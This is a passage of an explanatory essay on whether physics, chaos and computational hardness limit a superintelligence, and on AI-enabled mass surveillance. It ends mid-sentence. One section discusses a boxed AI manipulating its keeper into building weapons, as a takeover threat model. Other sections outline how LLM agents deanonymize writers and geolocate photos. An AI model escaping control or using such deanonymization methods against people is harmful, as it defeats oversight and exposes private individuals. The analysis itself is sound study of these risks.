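Here k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin) and T is the temperature of the surroundings. Erasing a bit turns two possible states, 0 or 1, into one, and the second law of thermodynamics requires this loss of disorder to be offset by heat released to the surroundings. At room temperature (300 K), the minimum is about 2.9 × 10^−21 joules per bit. A machine supplied with a gigawatt, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, can therefore erase at most about 3.5 × 10^29 bits a second.

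AI chips are nowhere near Landauer's limit. They use about 10^−12 joules per arithmetic operation. Even if each operation erases a few thousand bits, chips could become about 100,000 times more efficient before reaching the limit. Colder machines could go further. In principle, a "reversible" computer, which never erases anything, could avoid the limit altogether, though engineers have built only small prototypes.

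Physics also limits how much information a given amount of matter can process and store. Hans Bremermann calculated in the 1960s, from quantum mechanics and E = mc², that a kilogram of matter can process at most about 1.4 × 10^50 bits a second. Jacob Bekenstein showed in 1981 that a region of limited size and energy can hold only a limited amount of information. The maximum number of bits is about 2.6 × 10^43 times the mass in kilograms times the radius in metres, so a one-kilogram ball with a radius of 10 centimetres could hold no more than about 2.6 × 10^42 bits.

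Genewein and colleagues list all four limits in a table of constraints on any ASI. These limits rule out infinite speed and memory, but they are so far above what brains or present computers can do that an ASI could still have an enormous advantage over people.

### Twelve bounces of a pinball

Every measurement has finite precision. The resulting error usually stays small, but in a chaotic system it grows exponentially, so detailed prediction fails after a limited time. Jeffrey Heninger worked out an example for AI Impacts, using a simplified game of pinball.

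Three round disks of radius R stand in a triangle, with a gap of at least L between any two. The table is flat and frictionless, the ball rebounds perfectly, and the player wants it to bounce among the disks for as long as possible. Now compare two possible paths of the ball that start out parallel, a tiny distance db apart:

1. A path that would pass the centre of a disk at distance b hits the disk at an angle θ, where b = R sin θ. The two paths therefore hit it at slightly different angles, and the difference is dθ = db / (R cos θ).
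2. The ball leaves the disk at the same angle at which it arrived, so the collision changes its direction by 2θ. The two paths now point in directions that differ by 2dθ.
3. The ball travels at least a distance L to the next disk. By then the paths are at least 2L dθ apart, which equals 2L db / (R cos θ). Because cos θ is never more than 1, the gap is at least 2L/R times as wide as before.

With R = 2 cm and L = 5 cm, each bounce multiplies the uncertainty by at least 5. The table starts from an uncertainty of 10^−10 metres, about the diameter of an atom.

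| Bounces | Growth | Uncertainty in the ball's position |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.1 nanometres |
| 3 | 125 | 12.5 nanometres |
| 6 | 15,625 | 1.6 micrometres |
| 9 | about 2 million | 0.2 millimetres |
| 12 | about 244 million | 2.4 centimetres |

After 12 bounces, the uncertainty in the ball's position is larger than the radius of a disk, so a ball predicted to hit the centre of a disk might miss it completely. More thinking doesn't help, because calculating the geometry isn't the difficult part.

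Better measurement helps only a little, because a thousandfold gain in precision adds just log 1000 / log 5, or about 4.3 bounces. A player who could place the ball to within a tenth of a millimetre could predict about three bounces, and a machine a million times more precise could predict about 12. Machines could therefore improve on human prediction even here, but they would soon reach a limit.

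Heninger treats the diameter of an atom as the best precision that physics allows, citing Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, by which a more exact position means a less exact velocity. This limit is too strict for an object as heavy as a pinball, which weighs about 80 grams. At ordinary speeds, the principle alone would allow a precision of around 10^−17 metres, enough to predict about 22 bounces. The diameter of an atom makes more sense as a practical limit, since the ball and the disks consist of atoms that jiggle with heat. But the correction also supports Heninger's main point, because ten million times more precision extends the prediction by only ten bounces.

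### Weather

The atmosphere is the best-known chaotic system. Heninger and Johnson write that after about 10 days, weather simulations do worse than a guess based on the location's historical averages. Forecasts within that range have improved roughly linearly over time. Heninger and Johnson suspect that computing power has grown exponentially while each further improvement has become exponentially harder.

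Ten days was the limit of those simulations, but meteorologists have usually put the limit for the atmosphere itself at about two weeks. AI has improved forecasts up to about that point. GenCast, a Google DeepMind model published in December 2024, forecasts 15 days ahead and beat the leading European system on 97% of the measures its developers compared. It produces many possible versions of the coming weather, which give forecasters useful probabilities but not the certainty Laplace imagined.

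Probabilities often remain predictable when details are not. Forecasters can't tell whether it will rain in Paris on a given day next July, but they can predict that the month will be warmer than January. Heninger and Johnson expect that a superintelligence could be better than people at finding such statistical patterns. They add that in some chaotic systems the statistics also change unpredictably, or depend on how the system started.

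How far ahead a chaotic system can be predicted also varies enormously. One measure is the Lyapunov time, the time in which an uncertainty grows about 2.7-fold. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) puts it at under a second for chaotic activity in nerve cells and probably at least 100,000 years for the churning of rock in the Earth's mantle. Chaos in the mantle is therefore too slow to prevent earthquake forecasts, which are difficult because nobody can measure well what happens inside a fault and because rock breaks quickly after a very slow build-up. A superintelligence with better instruments might forecast earthquakes much better than people can.

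### Controlling what nobody can predict

In some stories about superintelligence, an AI locked in a box says something that slightly changes its keeper's tone of voice in the next conversation. This sets off a chain of events that ends with factories building weapons for the AI. AI Impacts calls such plans ridiculous, because at some point the outcome will depend on something chaotic. This seems right for any long plan that the AI can't correct along the way.

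But Heninger's limit of 12 bounces assumes that nobody touches the ball after the launch, and few plans run that way. If a machine could nudge the ball after every bounce and put it back on course to within a tenth of a millimetre, the error would grow to about half a millimetre by the next disk, and the machine would then correct it again. The ball could keep bouncing indefinitely, and the machine would never need to predict more than one bounce ahead. The mathematician John von Neumann hoped people would treat the weather this way. In Freeman Dyson's paraphrase, he expected to predict the stable processes and control the unstable ones.

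Skilled people already manage chaos without predicting it. Professional pinball players catch the ball with the flippers and send it up ramps that return it to them, which keeps it away from the chaotic part of the table. Farmers who can irrigate their fields and store grain do not need to know the weather months ahead.

To control a chaotic system, a controller must keep measuring it and be able to push it. If the connection breaks, the errors start growing again. AI Impacts notes that anyone who steered the weather by seeding clouds would have to adjust the effort daily. An opponent can also resist control, or make its moves unpredictable by choosing them at random. An AI with sensors and machines everywhere could therefore control chaotic systems much more often than an AI that could only send messages, even if the two were equally intelligent.

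A more general objection is that arguments from chaos seem to rule out things people have already done. If plans need prediction, and chaos makes much of the world unpredictable, then people shouldn't be able to achieve much either, yet they have walked on the Moon. Showing that chaos would keep a superintelligence close to the human level would require showing that people have already found nearly all the regularities worth finding, which is hard to believe while science continues to progress.

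The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argue more narrowly that intelligence helps more with short-term goals, where detailed prediction works, than with long-term ones, where the best anyone can do is follow rules of thumb. In Swedish data, doctors, lawyers and economists had higher cognitive ability than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives. Barak and Edelman conclude that human leaders with AI advisers could compete with a superintelligence. AI Impacts doubts this, because intelligence still helps somewhat in a chaotic world and people are bad at many things that don't look inherently unpredictable. The Swedish figures could also mean only that chief executives need charm as well as intelligence.

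Chaos makes the details of some systems impossible to predict far ahead, but it gives little reason to expect people to keep up with a much more intelligent planner.

### Questions that no program can answer

A machine cannot compute everything, even from perfect data. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can solve the halting problem, the task of telling, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop or run forever.

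The proof works by contradiction. Suppose someone had written such a program, called H. Someone could then use H to write a program D that takes the code of any program P, runs H to predict whether P stops when given its own code as input, and does the opposite. Now give D its own code. If H predicts that D stops, D runs forever, and if H predicts that D runs forever, D stops. H is wrong in either case, so H cannot exist.

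The same trick works against Laplace's intelligence. A lamp could be wired to a device that reads a published forecast of whether the lamp will be on at noon and then does the opposite. Any forecast the device can read will be false, however much the forecaster knows about the wiring. The forecaster can still make a correct forecast if it keeps it hidden from the device.

Kurt Gödel found similar limits on mathematical proof five years before Turing's result. If a set of axioms is consistent, can be listed by a program, and is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, then some true statements about numbers cannot be proved from it. Gödel's work was the foundation for later research on the limits of computation, according to Quanta Magazine's *Complexity Theory's 50-Year Journey to the Limits of Knowledge* (2023).

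If an ASI is a computer program, both theorems apply to it, but they concern methods that must work in every case. A program can still determine whether many particular programs stop, and mathematicians still find new theorems to prove. So there are questions a superintelligence could not answer, but there is no reason to think they include the ones it would need to answer to gain power.

### Problems that take too long

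Many questions have answers that a program could find in principle, but only after an impractically long search. The standard example is 3-SAT. It starts with variables that can each be true or false, and a list of conditions that each involve three of them, such as "A is true, or B is true, or C is false". The task is to find out whether some combination of values satisfies every condition.

The obvious method is to try every combination. With n variables there are 2^n combinations, so each extra variable doubles the work. A computer with the mass of the Earth, running at Bremermann's limit for the present age of the universe, could process about 3.5 × 10^92 bits. At one bit per combination, that is enough to try every combination of 307 variables.

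But checking a proposed answer is easy, since a program only has to go down the list of conditions. P is the class of problems that a program can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size n, such as n². NP is the class of problems whose answers a program can check in polynomial time. 3-SAT is NP-complete, so a fast method for 3-SAT would give a fast method for every problem in NP.

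Whether P equals NP is the most important open question in the field. Most researchers suspect that the classes differ. If they were equal, and the fast method were practical, a computer could find proofs and good designs about as easily as it checks them, and could break most of the codes that protect data. The theorist Lance Fortnow recalled on his blog, Computational Complexity (2026), an old joke that someone who proved P = NP would collect $7 million instead of $1 million, because the method would also solve the other six Millennium Prize Problems.

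Fortnow thinks AI has brought much of this benefit anyway. In *Respect the P v NP Problem* (Computational Complexity, 2026), he calls the present situation "Optiland", a world that has most of the good consequences of P = NP but where cryptography still works.

### What changed in 2026

Until October 2026, many results about hard problems depended on the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999. According to ETH, solving 3-SAT takes exponential time in the worst case. More precisely, for some constant ε above zero, no method can solve every case with n variables in time proportional to 2^(εn).

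AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted it. Their algorithms count all the solutions of a 3-SAT problem in time

2^O(n log log n / √log n)

The exponent shrinks as a fraction of n as n grows, which contradicts ETH. But the fraction shrinks extremely slowly. If we ignore the constant hidden in the O and take logarithms to base 2, the exponent is still three quarters of n when there are 2^64 variables. It falls to half of n at 2^256 variables, or about 10^77.

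Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, calculated how large a problem must be before the new method beats the best older ones. For counting solutions when there are as many conditions as variables, Anthropic's version would win only above about 2^33,858 conditions. Majdoddin's improvements lowered this to about 2^420, still far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. For 3-SAT in general, the estimated crossover is 2^(8.6 billion) variables. Majdoddin also proved that no algorithm of the same general design could gain anything below about 2^6000 variables, so better engineering won't make this approach usable.

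The theory needed less revision than some researchers feared. Daniel Lokshtanov thought that around 50 of his papers might become irrelevant or need another look, according to NDTV's *AI May Have Disproved A 27-Year-Old Computer Science Theory*. But *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) showed that many results still hold under an older and weaker assumption, the Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990. Under this hypothesis, no method solves satisfiability problems of length L in time 2^(L^(1−ε)), for any ε above zero. The new algorithms don't violate it, because L/√log L eventually exceeds L^0.99 or any other power of L with an exponent below 1.

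The surviving results are slightly weaker. For a version of 3-SAT whose diagram can be drawn on a page without crossing lines, ETH had implied that the exponent in the running time must grow at least in proportion to n^0.5. The older hypothesis still rules out every power of n below a half, such as n^0.499.

In November AI also proved that a problem is hard. The problem concerns two numbers calculated from a square grid of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. For a 2 × 2 grid with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For a 13 × 13 grid, both have more than six billion terms, according to NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem*. A well-known shortcut gets the determinant with fewer than a thousand multiplications, but nobody had found one for the permanent.

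Leslie Valiant conjectured in 1979 that no sequence of additions and multiplications computes the permanent of a grid of numbers in a number of steps that grows only polynomially with the grid's size. On 23 November, Anthropic and OpenAI published separate AI-written proofs that he was right, with versions that a computer can check. The result, written VP ≠ VNP, is the algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP, which remains open. The theorist Scott Aaronson wrote that, for the first time, he felt a proof of P ≠ NP might not be far off, according to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP*.

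The next day OpenAI published results that include a faster method for multiplying two n × n grids of numbers and a limit on how fast any method can be. Root.cz reports that the new method takes time that grows as n^2.25, and that no method can have a lower exponent in the standard arithmetic model. AI can therefore find a shortcut that people have missed for decades and also prove a limit that would apply to a superintelligence as much as to people.

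### Does hardness cap AI?

Some sceptics argue that AI will be limited because some problems are very hard to compute. The writer Ramez Naam points out that computing power per dollar has grown trillions of times since the 1950s, yet simulating molecules is still difficult because the work grows much faster than the size of the molecule. Naam then supposes that designing a mind is similar, with the effort growing as the square of the mind's intelligence. An AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could then design a mind only √2, or about 1.4, times as intelligent as the team. That mind would be about 70% as intelligent as the AI that designed it, so there would be no runaway improvement. The technologist Nathan Myhrvold argues more loosely that some mathematical problems will always be too hard for computers, so people will always have work.

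The essayist Gwern sets out this line of thought in *Complexity no Bar to AI* and attacks nearly every step. In outline, the argument runs:

- Most tasks that an intelligent agent faces are hard in the technical sense.
- On a hard task, even the best agent can handle only slightly larger cases than its rivals.
- Slightly larger cases bring only slightly larger rewards, and these have small long-term effects.
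- AI will therefore change little.

Gwern's main objection is that a hard problem is usually hard only for a method that must find the exact best answer in the worst case. People and machines rarely need that. The travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities, is at least as hard as anything in NP. Researchers have still found the shortest route through 85,900 cities, and a route through 1.9 million places around the world that is within 0.05% of the shortest possible length. Programs routinely solve practical satisfiability problems with millions of variables, although an exhaustive search could not handle 308 variables. A fast randomised method can also approximate the permanent to any desired accuracy when none of the numbers in the grid is negative.

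Gwern adds that an agent can often change the problem. For example, a warehouse robot that sees poorly can follow barcodes on the floor. The theory also leaves out the difference between a fast and a slow machine when both face the same growth in difficulty, and that difference may decide a contest. Naam's calculation assumes a fixed amount of computing power, whereas a capable AI could acquire more. Chess and Go are hard in exactly the sense Myhrvold has in mind, but machines now beat everyone at both.

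In a passage that Gwern quotes, Aaronson argues that robots could defeat humanity if they had better rules of thumb than the ones evolution gave people. They wouldn't have to solve every NP problem quickly.

Adams (2026) argues in *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is* that hardness is a more reliable guide to what AI can do than intelligence, which has no technical definition. A complexity researcher who posts as lazygraduatestudent agreed only partly with Gwern, arguing that many problems are difficult in practice as well as in theory and that AI may never be able to predict chaotic systems very well. The researcher added that this doesn't make AI safe.

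The events of 2026 bear out much of Gwern's case. The essay lists seven ways around a hardness result, roughly from the least to the most important in practice. Hoping that a widely believed conjecture is false falls under the first. ETH did turn out to be false, but this had no practical effect. Impagliazzo expected no immediate consequences for almost anyone outside the field, according to The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret*. The proof that VP ≠ VNP also had no practical effect, because nobody had been relying on a fast way to compute permanents. An AI's ability to plan or invent in December 2026 doesn't depend on either result.

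Computational hardness matters most directly to power in codebreaking, because a machine that could break every code could read almost anything. Nothing published in 2026 gives a machine that ability. But a system with unbroken codes can still be insecure. Gwern lists ways the US National Security Agency obtained protected data without breaking the codes, such as planting hardware in computers during shipping, tapping private cables and stealing keys. An AI with ordinary skill at hacking or bribery might use the same methods.

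### From general limits to particular feats

Genewein and colleagues' table of limits also covers physical manipulation. Some arrangements of matter are logically possible but can't be built with finite energy and space, and even those that can be built take time and materials.

Such limits rarely settle whether an ASI could perform a particular feat, as Genewein and colleagues concede. Simulating a whole human brain is an example. Published estimates of the computing power needed, collected by AI Impacts, run from 10^11 to 10^43 operations a second. If a simple model of each nerve cell is enough, the figure is at most about 10^17, and Landauer's limit would allow a gigawatt machine to run a huge number of brains at once. If the simulation has to follow the random motion of individual molecules, it needs about 10^43. Even at one erased bit per operation, that would take some 3 × 10^22 watts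 at room temperature, more than 100,000 times the power of all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Chaos in the brain might also make the simulation drift away from the original within a second. Landauer's limit can't settle which case applies, because that depends on how much of the molecular detail affects what a brain does, which nobody yet knows.

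## Observing everyone

A godlike system would know what people everywhere are doing. This requires much less than Laplace's picture did, because it concerns the present and doesn't need great precision. A microphone can pick up a conversation without measuring the position of every air molecule. Physics doesn't forbid watching eight billion people at that level of detail, but somebody would have to build and run the equipment, which takes more than intelligence.

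### The surveillance chain

Surveillance takes five steps, and an observer who fails at any one of them ends up either ignorant or unable to act.

| Step | What it needs | What more intelligence adds |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Phones, cameras and microphones in the right places | Better placement, and more information from poor recordings |
| Transmission | Networks, power and access to the devices | Compression, so that there is less to send |
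| Storage | Hard drives and data centres | A better choice of what to keep |
| Interpretation | Computing power | Most of the work |
| Response | Police, soldiers or machines, and the authority or force to use them | A better choice of when and where to act |

Intelligence matters most for interpreting information, which used to require huge numbers of people. The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 90,000 full-time staff for a country of 16 million. At the same ratio, watching the whole world would take about 45 million. An interviewee in *Anthropic clash with Pentagon fuels government surveillance fears* (2026) said that analysis has replaced collection as the limit on surveillance. AI that reads and listens cheaply would remove much of that limit.

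The other steps depend more on hardware and authority. However intelligent a system is, it can't hear a conversation in a room without a sensor. It could sometimes do without permission, though, by hacking phones that people already carry.

### Recording every conversation

Compressed speech remains easy to understand at about 16 kilobits, or 2,000 bytes, a second. At that rate, recording one person around the clock produces about 173 megabytes a day, and recording 8 billion people produces about 1.4 exabytes, where an exabyte is a billion gigabytes. The table compares this with video and with written transcripts, assuming that people speak 16,000 words a day and that a word takes six bytes.

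| What the observer keeps | Per person per day | Everyone, per day | Everyone, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video at 1 megabit a second | 10.8 gigabytes | 86 exabytes | about 32,000 exabytes |
| Audio at 16 kilobits a second | 173 megabytes | 1.4 exabytes | about 500 exabytes |
| Transcripts of speech | 96 kilobytes | 0.0008 exabytes | 0.28 exabytes |

Manufacturers ship more than 1,000 exabytes of hard drives a year, so the audio would fill less than half of their output. At $20 per terabyte, the drives would cost about $10 billion a year, not counting buildings, electricity and spare copies. Sending the recordings would take 128 terabits a second, while international internet links already carry more than 1,000. If manufacturers shipped 2,000 exabytes of drives a year, a year of video would fill more than ten years' output.

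The transcripts would fit on 10,000 large hard drives. Reading them would also be affordable. Language models process text in pieces called tokens, and 16,000 words is about 21,000 tokens. If a cheap model cost 10 cents per million tokens, reading everything everyone says would cost about $6 billion a year, plus the cost of turning the sound into text.

Li (2026) argues in *On the Dynamics of Observation and Semantics* that any observer with limited memory and energy must discard most of what reaches it. An observer who keeps only transcripts loses the tone of voice and background sounds, such as a drill, before knowing whether they will matter.

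The main difficulty is getting a working sensor near everyone. About a quarter of the world's people don't use the internet, and recording them would require new devices. Secret recording through existing phones would use 173 megabytes of data a day, or more than 5 gigabytes a month, enough for many owners to notice on their bills. A phone that made the transcript itself would need to send only 96 kilobytes a day, which is easy to hide, but the extra processing would drain the battery.

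### Bostrom's "high-tech panopticon"

Nick Bostrom's 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* contains the best-known design for watching everyone. Using deliberately Orwellian names, Bostrom imagined that each person wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with microphones and with cameras that point in all directions. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and sound, and AI classifies what the wearer is doing. If something looks suspicious, the system sends the recording to a "freedom officer", who can question the wearer or send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. People may take off the tag only in places with enough sensors of their own.

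Bostrom calculated that the system could cover the whole world for less than 1% of world output if the cost fell to about $140 per person per year, or about $1.1 trillion a year for 8 billion people. He did not show that anyone could build it for that. Staff alone could be expensive. If each tag raised one alarm a month and an officer spent five minutes on it, the world would need four million full-time officers, unless AI did most of their work too.

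Bostrom discussed the idea because he worried about future inventions. He compared technological progress to drawing balls from an urn. So far humanity has not drawn a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilization that discovers it. His example was a nuclear weapon that anyone could make from glass, metal and batteries. He thought it plausible that more than one person in a million would use it whatever the punishment, and if each destroyed a city, civilization would not survive. Nobody could ban such common materials, so the police would have to catch these people during their preparations, which means watching everyone. Because the warning might come only hours or days ahead, a government might need to build the surveillance system in advance and leave it mostly switched off.

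Bostrom does not conclude in the paper whether the benefits outweigh the danger of what he calls "turnkey totalitarianism". He told the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell that the paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance". In *On the vulnerable world hypothesis*, Brewer (2022) examined the argument's assumptions and the drawbacks of surveillance, and concluded that watching everyone in real time is not currently a good idea.

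This design doesn't require a superintelligence, because much weaker AI could classify ordinary activities on video. The hard part is political, because governments would have to force everyone to wear a tag. If one country refused, its people would go unmonitored, and Bostrom notes that a single gap like this could be fatal if the danger were an engineered pandemic.

### Identifying anonymous writers

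People who write under a pseudonym are protected largely by the effort it would take to identify them. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested how well this protection works against large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind chatbots.

The researchers began with 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles, so the researchers could check the agent's answers. They summarized each person's posts, removed names and other direct identifiers, and gave the result to an AI agent that could search the web. The agent correctly identified 226 people, or 67%. It named the wrong person in 25 cases and gave no answer in nearly all the others. Each search cost $1 to $4 and took minutes, while a human investigator might have needed hours.

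A larger test ran the other way. The researchers took 987 LinkedIn profiles and looked for the matching accounts among about 89,000 Hacker News users:

1. An LLM summarized what each account revealed about its owner.
2. A program converted the summaries into lists of numbers, so that similar summaries had similar numbers, and picked the 100 accounts closest to each profile.
3. One LLM chose the most likely account or rejected them all.
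4. A stronger LLM checked the choice and gave a confidence score, and the researchers discarded matches below a chosen score.

With the cutoff set so that 99% of the remaining answers were correct, the method found 45% of the people. An older method, which compared fixed attributes such as employers and cities, found 0.1%.

Adding candidates made the task harder, but only gradually. With the cutoff set so that 90% of answers were correct, the success rate was 68% among 1,000 candidates and 55% among 89,000. Lermen and colleagues extrapolated a rate of 27% for 100 million candidates, but that is more than a thousand times as many as they tested.

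These success rates probably overstate how often the agent would identify people who try to stay hidden. Someone who links a forum account to a job profile isn't being careful, and may have left more clues in the posts. Another test is closer to real anonymity. Anthropic had published interviews with 125 scientists after removing some identifying details, and the researchers ran their agent on 33 of them. By the researchers' own judgment, it correctly identified nine.

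Lermen and colleagues attribute the change mainly to lower cost, since a skilled investigator could use the same clues. Watching everyone therefore depends less on superhuman insight than on a very large amount of ordinary insight, which copies of an AI system can provide.

### Locating photographs

Road markings, plants or building styles in a photograph can reveal where someone was, even without a caption or location data. *Evaluation of Geolocation Capabilities of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) describes research in which OpenAI's model o3 located privacy-sensitive photographs much more accurately than non-experts did.

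Later systems combine a model with other tools. *GEO-Detective* (2025) describes an agent that works through several steps before it answers. The agent was more accurate on difficult photographs and answered "unknown" less than half as often. To test ways of protecting photographs against this kind of reasoning, researchers assembled 525 ordinary outdoor photographs from around the world for *Not Where You Think* (2026). They removed those that looked most like landmarks, because famous sights could make the tests too easy.

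Outperforming non-experts is a fairly weak test, because a determined observer could hire an expert. As with anonymous writing, the larger change is that a program can check millions of photographs that no expert would have looked at.

### How governments use AI to watch people

The best-documented case of mass surveillance with automated analysis is in Xinjiang, in western China. Chinese government documents published by the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists in 2019 describe a police data platform that flagged 24,412 people as suspicious in a single week of June 2017. Officials sent more than 15,000 of them to detention camps. The platform could have this effect without being especially accurate, because the authorities were willing to detain people on weak evidence.

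Pentagon staff have used Anthropic's model Claude mainly to sort through large amounts of raw intelligence, according to BGR's *Anthropic Rejected The Pentagon's Surveillance Push*. Such work is secret, so outsiders can't tell how much of it AI now does or how well.

#### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In January 2026 the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, asked to use Claude for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic refused two uses, mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Amodei (2026) pointed out in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that the government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record may reveal little, but AI could assemble them into "a comprehensive picture of any person's life", automatically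 and on a massive scale.

Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reports that the department replied that it had no interest in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, which its spokesman Sean Parnell said is illegal. The two sides seem to have meant different things by "mass surveillance". The Decoder's *Inside the Anthropic Pentagon breakdown* reports that the talks failed because the Pentagon wanted to use Claude to analyse bulk commercial data on American citizens. If buying such data is lawful, a promise to obey the law does not rule out what Amodei described.

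President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk, a label that shuts a supplier out of defence work. Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two laws.

Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticizing it, according to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) called the government's evidence "slim".

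A month later, an appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. The majority found the designation reasonable and accepted that restrictions on an AI model might cause military operations to fail (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse thought the court would probably agree (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026).

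Both cases concern how the government may treat a supplier, so neither is likely to settle how far it may use AI to watch people. Matthew Guariglia of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argues in Homeland Security Newswire's *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* that Congress should protect privacy by law instead of leaving it to private contract negotiations. One company's refusal is a weak barrier. According to The Decoder, OpenAI was already working on its own deal with the Pentagon while Anthropic's talks were failing.

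### Eight million false alarms

An observer who can see everyone still has to identify the few people who are planning an attack. If one person in a million is doing so, roughly the proportion Bostrom had in mind, there are 8,000 such people among 8 billion. An AI test that catches 99% of them and wrongly flags only 0.1% of everyone else would find 7,920, but it would also flag about 8 million innocent people. A flagged person would have only about a one in a thousand chance of planning an attack.

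A standard argument against mass surveillance has long been that it would produce more false alarms than investigators could handle. If each case took a person five hours, 8 million cases would keep 20,000 investigators busy for a year.

AI weakens the argument, because follow-up checks become cheap. At the $1 to $4 per search that Lermen and colleagues paid, a closer look at all 8 million people would cost between $8 million and $32 million. If each further check is as accurate as the first and makes its mistakes independently, the false alarms almost disappear:

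| Checks | Targets still flagged | Innocent people still flagged | Targets missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7,920 | about 8 million | 80 |
| 2 | 7,841 | about 8,000 | 159 |
| 3 | 7,762 | about 8 | 238 |

In practice the mistakes would not be independent. A novelist who researches explosives looks suspicious for the same reason each time a model reads the same search history. If the second check repeated the mistake for a tenth of the innocent people, 800,000 of them would still be under suspicion. Clearing them would take new evidence, perhaps from an interview or a search of their homes, which would again require staff and legal authority.

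Each check also lets more real targets go. This might be acceptable for ordinary crime, but Bostrom's system has to stop people who could each destroy a city, and even the 80 missed by the first test would be a catastrophe. A more sensitive test would catch more of them but also cause more false alarms.

It would also be hard to measure how accurate the test is. Lermen and colleagues estimated that if only one search in 10,000 had a match to find, their method could still find 9% of the matches, and 90% of its answers would be correct. To achieve this, it could wrongly name only about one in a million of the people without a match. The researchers tested 5,000 such people, far too few to measure an error rate that low. A test of who is planning an attack would be even harder to check, because there are few known attackers to try it on.

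The harm from false alarms depends on what happens to the people flagged. The operators of a surveillance system could accept millions of mistakes if flagged people were only watched more closely, but very few if they were arrested, unless the operators did not care about the innocent, as in Xinjiang.

### Encryption, deception and people who know they are watched

End-to-end encryption scrambles a message on the sender's phone so that only the recipient's phone can unscramble it. Anyone who intercepts the message still learns who contacted whom, when, and roughly how much they sent, which is often enough to map a group of friends or conspirators. An observer who controls the phone can get round the encryption, and Bostrom notes that the freedom tags would do so by filming everything that people type and read.

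People can also mislead those watching them by agreeing on code words, swapping phones or staging a conversation for the microphone. AI makes this easier too, since a program can invent thousands of false trails or rewrite a person's posts to remove identifying details. Lermen and colleagues are sceptical about rewriting, because the meaning of a text can reveal its author even after the wording has changed. Writing less works better. In a test with people who discussed films on two sets of forums, the method found 3% of those who had mentioned one film in both places and 48% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

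Hiding can itself attract attention. If nearly everyone carries a phone, someone who leaves theirs at home before a meeting stands out. This helps the observer only while few people leave their phones behind, and most of those who do will have innocent reasons, so flagging them adds to the false alarms.

People who know they are watched also behave differently. Bostrom expected them to become more guarded and conventional. The recordings would then show how people act in public, and would be a poorer guide to what they would do if they thought nobody could see them. This might suit a government that only wanted obedience, but it would hinder an observer that wanted to understand people.

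### Seeing behaviour and knowing thoughts

Even a complete record of behaviour does not include thoughts. Two people may buy the same fertilizer, one for a garden and the other for a bomb. An AI could look for differences in what else they bought, read and said, and would often guess correctly. But if the second person has never mentioned the plan or written anything down, the record may contain nothing that distinguishes the two until very late.

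Reading thoughts directly would take different sensors. In 2023 Jerry Tang, Alexander Huth and colleagues at the University of Texas at Austin had volunteers listen to 16 hours of stories in a brain scanner and trained a program on the scans. The program could then use a volunteer's brain activity to reconstruct the gist of a new story they heard, and sometimes of one they only imagined. It did barely better than chance on people whose scans it had not trained on. Volunteers could also defeat it by silently naming animals or telling themselves a different story.

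A more intelligent system might need less training data and might find ways around such tricks. It would still need a scanner, and the scanners in these experiments weigh several tonnes and require the person to lie still inside them. Without a portable device that measures the brain nearly as well, a system that watched everyone would have to infer their thoughts from what they do. People also make up their minds late and change them, so often there would be no settled intention to detect, and the system would have to predict the decision.

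## Predicting and persuading people

Predicting what people will do next takes more than a complete record of what they do. In stories about godlike AI, the system also builds a model of how each person thinks. It tests thousands of messages on the model and sends the real person the one that worked best. A system that could do this reliably to anyone could both predict people's choices and direct them.

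Prediction and persuasion don't always go together. A doctor may correctly predict that a patient will keep smoking but be unable to persuade them to stop, and an advertiser can raise sales without knowing who will buy.

### Predicting individual lives

The Fragile Families Challenge is the best-known test of how well anyone can predict a particular person's life. Matthew Salganik, Ian Lundberg and colleagues reported the results in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020). The challenge used a long-running study of more than 4,000 families with children born in large US cities around 2000. Teams of researchers received nearly 13,000 pieces of information about each family, from the child's birth to age nine. They also received six outcomes at age 15 for half of the families and had to predict the same outcomes for the rest. These included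 the child's school grades, the household's material hardship and whether the family had faced eviction.

In all, 160 teams submitted predictions, many of them made with machine learning. The organisers scored them with a measure called R²:

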